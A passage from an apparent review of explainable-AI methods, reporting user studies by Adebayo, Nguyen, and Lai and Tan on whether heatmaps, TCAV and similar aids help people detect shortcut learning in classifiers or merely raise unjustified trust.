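The study used the alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 throughout the network, and a composite of rules might have helped more. Predicting a network's output is also a different task from spotting a shortcut. In one example, the heatmap marked the rails below a train, which could make a developer suspect a shortcut even if it did not help anyone predict the network's next output.

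Adebayo and colleagues came closer to the work of a developer in their study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model themselves. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and the other nothing. The median ratings for faulty models were:

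| Explanation | Not told about shortcuts | Told about shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who used TCAV and knew about possible shortcuts rejected the faulty models. The heatmaps had some effect, since participants who saw them gave normal models a median rating of 4 and faulty ones a median of 3. But 3 is neutral, and a developer who is less enthusiastic about a model may still release it. The study did not test LRP heatmaps or SpRAy's clusters.

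Simpler aids may work just as well as heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues cite a large 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, which found that image heatmaps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images did.

Highlighting can also create unjustified trust. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people used an SVM to help them judge whether reviews were deceptive. Highlighted words increased their trust in the SVM's predictions even when the researchers had chosen the words at random.
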